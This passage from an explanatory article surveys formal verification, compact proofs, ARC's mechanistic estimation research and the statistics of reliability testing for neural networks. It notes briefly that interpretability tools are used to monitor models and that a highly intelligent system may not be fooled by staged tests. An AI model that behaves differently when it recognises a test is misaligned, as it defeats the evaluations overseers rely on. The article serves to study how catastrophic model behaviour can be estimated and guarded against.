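The Max-of-K networks have attention but no MLP layers, the layers of ReLU units that make up much of a typical transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an MLP. Its networks add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so there are only 3,481 inputs, and training continued until the networks got every one right. Each network has one layer of 512 ReLU units and about 200,000 weights.

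These networks represent numbers as angles. Earlier researchers had worked out that the MLP doubles an angle, but they had confirmed this only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that the ReLU units together approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \varphi)\big)\cos(kc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a + b - c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each unit adds one rectangle to the approximation, as in a Riemann sum.

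This makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP. Setting aside a linear part that is easy to handle exactly leaves a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2. At any point, a rectangle's height is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to where the unit evaluates the curve. Adding these errors over all units gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. The computation takes time proportional to the number of units.

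In the main network, the guaranteed error was between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent. A bound below 100 percent counts as non-trivial, but these bounds are more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles cancel out. They also bounded only the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

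Wu and colleagues bounded the accuracy of whole networks. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier builds an idealised network that exactly follows the explanation of how the trained network works. The idealised network is so symmetric that a single forward pass establishes how far the right answer's score leads on every input. The verifier then bounds how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the trained network must also be right.

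The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of these do not work the way the explanation describes. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and running every input took 2.2 seconds, a small enough saving that the proof is mainly useful for testing the explanation.

Turning an explanation of a network into a verifier tested it more strictly than the usual experiments did. Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network differently, and one had supported its explanation by altering parts of the network and observing what changed. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network where that explanation couldn't be right, and the results still supported it. When they turned the explanation into a verifier, it guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. They note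 that this doesn't refute the explanation, because their verifier may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

### A first attempt on a language model

People had to design each of these verifiers by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this design work. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal values, in all layers at once, as combinations of a limited list of features. The paper's main example uses a crosscoder with 1,536 features for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories.

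The proof would compare the model with the crosscoder's description one layer at a time. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a bound on the difference after layer $l$, $K_l$ the layer's Lipschitz constant, and $\delta_l$ the new error introduced at that layer. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

The bound therefore multiplies errors from layer to layer, just as overestimates multiply in a simple Lipschitz bound. Structureless errors would compound this way in any deep network unless a proof could show that they don't.

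A large part of $\delta_l$ comes from features that act on the same ReLU unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders so that one feature dominates each unit. Keeping only the dominant feature at each unit then preserved about 60 percent of the MLP's measured performance, compared with about 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. But training more strongly for this dominance made the crosscoder's overall description less accurate. The bounds are non-trivial within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the researchers have worked out the interaction error explicitly only for MLP layers.

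None of these proofs gives a non-trivial bound on the accuracy of a network with more than one layer. The largest networks with a compact proof of overall accuracy are one-layer networks trained on toy tasks, and the Max-of-K transformers have only around 10,000 weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations, but say that getting informative bounds for much larger models is an open problem.

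### How much do researchers understand?

Compact proofs need detailed explanations, and two leading teams have moved away from trying to produce complete ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress more directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change. It used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, and the team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

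More encouraging evidence came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that large language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main role (counting positive and negative activity separately). Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the reactions in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers the result important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

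Knowing a neuron's main function may not be enough for a proof. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model increased its loss by only 2.9 percent. That is a good reason to leave these activations out of an explanation, but the figure is an average over test data and doesn't limit how much they can matter on a particular input. A compact proof would have to bound their combined effect in the worst case.

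Worst-case bounds are still possible with only a partial understanding of a network if the unexplained part is small enough. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 dimensions unexplained, but the verifier can check the cases they allow. Wu and colleagues' proofs still work when some errors are unexplained, as long as the right answer's lead is larger than those errors. A large language model has far too many cases to check, and with current methods the worst-case errors would probably exceed any lead. Developers might be able to train models so that the unexplained part stays small, much as certified training makes networks easier to verify, but nobody has shown this for compact proofs of a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds and asking how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K experiment, is pursuing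 this idea. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes replacing explanations in words with mathematical ones, which could be used to estimate a network's behaviour without guaranteeing it.

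## Can a network's average behaviour be computed without running it?

ARC is researching how to deduce an estimate of a network's average output from its weights. This kind of shortcut can exist even for an irreducible system. The aim is to beat sampling, which runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and averages the results.

The average that matters most to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the probability of a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a model $M$ and a detector $C$ that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of $C(M(x))$ over inputs $x$ is then the probability of catastrophe, which developers could train the model to reduce. Sampling estimates this probability poorly, because a rare catastrophe may never appear in the sample. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) adds that a highly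 intelligent system may not be fooled by staged tests.

### Presuming independence

To make a heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, one assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a dependence, and then revises the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If $n$ and $n + 2$ were independent, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. But when $n$ is odd, so is $n + 2$, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lowers it to about one in 145, which fits the actual counts well.

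A heuristic argument gives only an estimate because a single unnoticed dependence can make it fail, whereas nothing learned later can invalidate a correct proof.

*Competing with sampling* has an example of how much such an argument can save. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

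$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

It takes about a million samples to estimate the probability of one condition, so 3 million are enough for all three. Without the explanation, someone would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see a single catastrophe. (Both figures are rough, since a million samples produce only one hit on average.)

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If the same strange inputs trigger all three, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation that identifies the conditions but misses the dependence between them would be badly misleading.

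ARC proposes scoring explanations by "surprise accounting", which adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once someone accepts it. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. With no explanation, each correct answer is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total is 1,000 bits. If a 50-bit fact about the weights implies all the answers, the total drops to 50. Listing the answers saves nothing, because the list takes 1,000 bits.

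### The matching sampling principle

If someone averages $N$ sampled outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by $N$. ARC writes $\varepsilon^2$ for $1/N$ and conjectures that, for every architecture, some estimator meets three conditions:

1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes.
2. Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
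3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

This is the matching sampling principle. In symbols, the second condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big],$$

where $G$ is the estimator, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi$ is an explanation of the network, and the input has two parts, $c$ and $x$. The principle doesn't conflict with the result that computing an average exactly is #P-hard, because it asks only for the accuracy that sampling already achieves.

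The estimator receives the explanation $\pi$ as advice because a network's weights can contain structure that is too hard for it to find. In the SHA-256 network, for example, only the publisher knew an input that produces the chosen hash. Training also uses a lot of computation to find good weights, and an estimator with time for a few thousand forward passes can't repeat all of it. ARC therefore allows an explanation up to a constant multiple of the weights' length. It expects these explanations to be written in a formal language and to be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

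This would let the explanation simply state the average. Splitting the input prevents that, because the explanation is written before the context $c$ is drawn at random, and the estimator has to give the average over $x$ for that $c$. There are far too many contexts for the explanation to list every answer.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so in a second version of the principle, an algorithm builds the explanation while observing the training run. This takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining costs as much as training, the developer's total cost doubles, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

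A wrong explanation in a compact proof can only weaken the bound, but the estimator doesn't have to check its explanation, so a user has to trust the process that produced it. ARC doesn't require a check because a training process might try many random networks and keep one whose average is unusually high by pure luck. The explaining algorithm can report that this happened, but there may be no short way to prove it. If the estimator had to verify its explanation, ARC would allow it extra time by a factor of the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

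ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but without that condition the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two. As a rule of thumb, a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling. It may still run the network on some inputs, as long as its estimate doesn't rely on them being typical. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0 over $2^n$ possible inputs, but the network returns 1 on the hundred inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because there is no known structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

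Running the network can even be the right approach. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it returns 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no deeper reason why it is 49 percent. The estimator can then use an explanation of which bits matter and run the circuit on each of their combinations.

Sampling's squared error after $N$ runs is proportional to $1/N$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. ARC had hoped that mechanistic estimators could do better than match sampling, and conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a modest, logarithmic speed-up. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) announced that this conjecture is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found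 the counterexample and the disproof. The speed-up does exist in several cases, including estimating the share of true/false settings that satisfy a random logical formula. The disproof doesn't refute ARC's original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling.

### Pushing a distribution through the layers

ARC's main method for neural networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

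We can illustrate the method by adding one more unit on top of the two-unit network from the section on verifiers, so that the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is $1 - 1 = 0$, so they are independent.
2. Applying ReLU to a Gaussian with variance 2 gives a mean of $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$ and a variance of about 0.682. These are the figures for $h_1$ and $h_2$.
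3. So $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ has a mean of 0.128 and a variance of 1.363.
4. This quantity isn't Gaussian, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each zero half the time. Treating it as Gaussian anyway gives an estimate of 0.533 for the average output.

The true average is 0.526. Sampling would need about 19,000 forward passes for its typical error to be as small as this estimate's. Only the last step of the calculation was approximate. Including the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, changes the estimate to 0.523 and roughly halves the error.

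*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to networks with many layers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary feedforward network.) The algorithm tracks all cumulants up to some order $K$. It calculates exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes them. It approximates each activation function with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, dropping the higher terms.

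A random network's average behaviour can be computed accurately without running it if the network is wide, because each unit then adds up many weakly related values, and such sums are close to Gaussian. The mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ for a network of width $n$.

The naive version of the algorithm fails because some of the terms it drops aren't small. The covariance between two different units typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so terms involving only different units can be dropped. But a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink, so terms in which a unit is repeated need a more exact treatment. Removing this correction and a related one stopped the error from falling with width.

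Storage is the other difficulty. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. The best version of the algorithm stores the highest-order table in a factored form that is $n$ times smaller.

### Better than sampling on wide random networks

For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of order $\varepsilon$, because it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes of about $n^2$ operations each. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm achieves the same order of error in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ faster. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and applies when sampling would need at least about $n^2$ runs to reach the target precision. The error is an average over random weights,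 so the result doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Drawing the inputs more evenly, a standard technique, improved sampling by at most about a factor of ten.

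The algorithm did even better on rare events. The researchers changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, and an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695 will usually not occur in that many samples. Yet the algorithm's relative error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695, and it outperformed every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

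These figures count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised. The restriction to random weights and a fixed depth is a bigger limitation. The researchers don't know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required precision keeps increasing.

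Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can adjust the weights to improve the estimated value without running the network on any examples. The training worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

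### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a competition platform, ran a public contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. The score combined squared error with the share of the budget used. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

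The contest used deeper networks than the four-layer experiment. The warm-up round had eight layers of 256 units, and Phase 1 had 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to give cumulant methods a better chance.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), one contestant's survey of the published write-ups, reports that several teams ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 inputs, arranged to cover all directions as evenly as possible. The best analytic method in the survey cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77 percent but was still about eight times worse than this kind of sampling. Another team tested the limits of such methods by replacing quantities inside an estimator with their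 true values. Even with perfect means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would have placed only around fifth on the public leaderboard, so poor implementation alone does not explain why the analytic methods lost.

*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, reports the opposite result for Phase 2. 504aldo was in about tenth place on the public leaderboard in September, with a cumulant method that scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. ARC's third-order algorithm would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7, so most of the work went into reducing the computation it needed. The largest late gain in accuracy came from guessing part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, with one fitted number per layer. 504aldo doesn't know why this works. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

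Sampling won on the deep, narrow networks, and analysis was far ahead on the wider, shallower ones. The Phase 2 scores come from the public leaderboard, while the prize ranking depends on a separate run with new networks. But a 200-fold lead is unlikely to disappear on networks of the same kind.

The reversal fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that their method's error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The ratio $L/n$ was $32/256 = 1/8$ in Phase 1 and $16/1024 = 1/64$ in Phase 2, so with third-order cumulants the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower in Phase 2. The ratio was also 1/64 in the four-layer experiment, where the method easily beat sampling. jamesrahenry measured the crossover directly and found that analysis beats sampling at greater depths as the width grows. The Phase 1 networks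 had almost exactly the depth and width at which the two approaches tie.

The contest also showed how unclear "mechanistic" is in practice. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* express less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. 504aldo's method doesn't sample, but it includes 16 constants fitted to example networks. It is hard to say whether using numbers that someone fitted but can't explain counts as deduction from the weights.

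### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can change that. Let $a$ and $b$ independently be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $c = ab$. All three have mean 0 and every pair is independent, yet $abc$ is always 1. A method that tracks only means and covariances would estimate the average of $abc$ as 0. A network trained to detect combinations of features might contain many such relationships, of higher order and among thousands of units, which would be too many to track.

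ARC hopes the explanation will show which cumulants to track. It compares the task to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the explanation covers the structure and cumulant propagation handles the rest. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For instance, if a network begins by applying a one-way function to its weights, the structure that matters may be in the function's output, and a description of the weights could miss it.

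So far, progress on trained weights has been limited. In 2025 ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer.

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, shows how early this work is. Several of these networks are trained to read a list of numbers and return the position of the second largest. ARC has explained a network with 10 parameters, which reads two numbers, down to about one error in 13,000. It more or less understands one with 32 parameters, which reads three. It has not understood one that reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters, while GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many. ARC has challenged others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can.

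Researchers understand the Max-of-4 transformers fairly well, even though they are much larger than the AlgZoo networks, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A lack of computing power doesn't explain it either, because the AlgZoo networks are so small. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key challenge.

Wu and Hilton (2025) made the one attempt so far on actual language models. They tried to estimate how often small transformers output a particular rare word when the input is random text from a simple, precisely defined distribution, and they compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare word more likely, then corrects for that choice. For example, if the chosen inputs make the word 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation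 runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values, and calculates how often those values would be extreme enough to produce the word.

Hilton's *Low probability estimation* explains that both approaches use the model's internals and that both did better than naive sampling. But importance sampling, which works by running the model, did better than extrapolation. The experiment supports the idea that access to the weights helps in estimating the probability of rare events, though it is much weaker evidence that deduction can replace running the network.

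### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

The matching sampling principle depends on the idea that any network behaviour very unlikely to arise by chance has a short explanation. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a conjecture with no undefined terms.

A reversible circuit on $3n$ bits maps different input strings to different output strings of the same length. Of its possible inputs, $2^{2n}$ end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, so about $2^n$ of them should. The probability that none does is roughly $e^{-2^n}$, which is below $10^{-444}$ for $n = 10$, so if a circuit produces no such outputs from these inputs, it is natural to suspect a reason.

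The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a fast program can recognise such reasons. Specifically, for every circuit with the property, some short piece of advice would make the program accept the circuit, but no such advice would exist for 99 percent of random circuits. The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance is not a proof. Requiring a proof would probably be too strict, since some true properties are unlikely to have short proofs.

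Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proposed using random neural networks instead of circuits. The networks' outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent, since otherwise a striking pattern might not be a coincidence. They proved that wide random networks meet this requirement exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. Ordinary ReLU fails because it never returns a negative number, so the values for any two inputs share a positive part and become more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output fixes this. The proposal brings the conjecture closer to the systems ARC cares about, but it doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true.

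If the conjecture is false, some systems behave in an extraordinarily unlikely way for no reason that a fast program could confirm, even with advice. An estimator that relies on explanations would probably misjudge those systems, and ARC would lose much of its reason for expecting deduction to match sampling in every case. The exceptions might all be artificial, in which case ARC's approach could still work for networks produced by ordinary training. A disproof is unlikely any time soon, because it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a fast program could decide whether a circuit has the property without any advice, so the conjecture would hold. Evidence against the conjecture is more likely to come from cryptography, in the form of a circuit that has the property for a reason that no efficient check seems able to confirm.

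### Is matching sampling enough?

Even if the matching sampling principle were proved, much work would remain before anyone could use it on a deployed model. Like a verifier, an estimator needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a catastrophe, and nobody has either for a chatbot. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists a well-defined function for scoring outputs among the requirements of ARC's plan.

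The error condition is also too weak for rare catastrophes. If an event has probability $p$, the variance of the detector's output is about $p$, so an estimator that matches $N$ samples may have a squared error of up to $p/N$. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller than $p/N$ whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. So an estimator can satisfy the condition by ignoring the events that sampling would miss.

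ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but this hope is not part of the conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". The rare-event results on random networks are encouraging because the estimates were good for probabilities far below $1/N$. But on the trained language models that Wu and Hilton studied, the best method still had to run the model.

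## How small a failure rate can testing establish?

Anyone who can run a network can test it, and the statistics of testing apply to networks of any size because they don't involve the weights. The strength of the conclusion depends on the number of tests.

Suppose a system fails on a randomly drawn input with probability $p$. It passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

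$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To establish a failure rate below one in a million with 95 percent confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The 299 draws in Wilks's bound come from the same formula, since 3/299 is about 1 percent. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes only about 6.9 million tests, but each halving of the failure rate bound doubles the number of tests. A single failure among the $n$ tests raises the 95 percent bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

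### A billion hours without a failure

The best-known reliability target is civil aviation's, which is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But if we count hours instead of tests, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure to establish that rate, or about 340,000 years.

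Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If a system fails with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight, it runs for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel reduces that average to 114 years.

Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first and the sixth bug removed. Extrapolating this trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.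 A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free tests has to restart after each one. It also has to restart after a network is retrained, because retraining can change every weight.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input per day but each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure shrinks to 1.3 years. An image classifier with no memory of earlier images often qualifies, because a graphics card can run it millions of times in an hour, but an agent whose actions change its later inputs usually doesn't.

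Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. Such tests still leave doubts, mainly about the simulation itself and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. If the oracle never detects some type of failure, more tests won't reveal it.

### What other evidence can add

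Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier beliefs with test results. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe what the observer believed beforehand. An observer with no prior belief has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Now take an observer with $a = 1$ who already gives the system an even chance of surviving a million hours, so that $b$ is a million. A clean test of 1,000 hours raises that figure to 1,001,000. Practically all of this observer's confidence was there before the test.

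Such a strong prior is hard to justify. A developer's track record contributes little. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, and even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones. Redundancy would help more if programs failed independently, because two reliable programs would then almost never fail together. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

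Proofs can help more because they bear on whether any fault exists. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for the "probability of perfection", as opposed to evidence for a low failure rate. A partial proof can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the method of Li and colleagues divides the input space into boxes, and the boxes proved safe hold 97 percent of the probability. Failures can then occur only in the other 3 percent. If $n$ tests drawn only from that part all pass, they bound the overall failure rate by $0.03 \times 3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes 90,000 tests instead of 3 million.

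Some doubt remains about any such argument, and it limits what the argument can establish. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating this doubt formally. For example, if an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise, the probability of failure on the next use could be just over 1 percent, with the expert's doubt contributing about a hundred times as much as the claimed failure rate.

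Regulators have dealt with these limits in different ways. British nuclear guidelines barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per use for safety-critical software. The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although its guidance acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini say they did not propose a universal limit such as $10^{-4}$, because the evidence testers can collect varies from system to system.

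### A robustness guarantee made from random noise

Random tests easily miss tiny pockets of adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that these pockets do no harm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any classifier $f$ and defines a smoothed classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ adds random noise to it and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give the noisy copies. Very few of these copies fall in a tiny pocket, so the pocket has little effect on the label.

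The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. Suppose there are two labels and $f$ gives label A to noisy copies of an image $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, which is greater than 1/2. Then $g$ returns A for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $p_A$ is 84 percent, $R$ is about $\sigma$, and at 97.7 percent it is about $2\sigma$. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With more than two labels, the formula still holds if all the others count as one rival.

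The noisy copies form a cloud centred on $x$, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. Among all classifiers that give A the same share of the original cloud, A's share falls fastest for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. That boundary lies a distance $R$ from $x$, and A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses it. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any $f$.

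Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues run $f$ on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and estimate a lower bound with 99.9 percent confidence. In the best case, when all the copies get the same label, the bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. A million copies with the same label would increase the radius only to about $4.3\sigma$.

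This method worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence did. With a 50-layer network as $f$, it certified 49 percent of test images as correctly labelled at a radius of 0.5, and the same smoothed classifier got 67 percent right without an attack. At a radius of 3, the corresponding figures were 12 percent certified and 44 percent right without an attack. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

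The certificate covers $g$, not $f$, which may still have an adversarial example right next to $x$. It also applies only near $x$, and each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. In use, a computer has to approximate $g$ by sampling as well. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds and gave no answer 12 percent of the time. An attacker may be able to make this happen much more often.

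Within these limits, the result is much stronger than ordinary testing could provide, because it covers every change within the radius. This is possible because averaging over known noise limits how fast the vote can shift as the input changes, so sampling only has to measure one probability.

### Conformal verification

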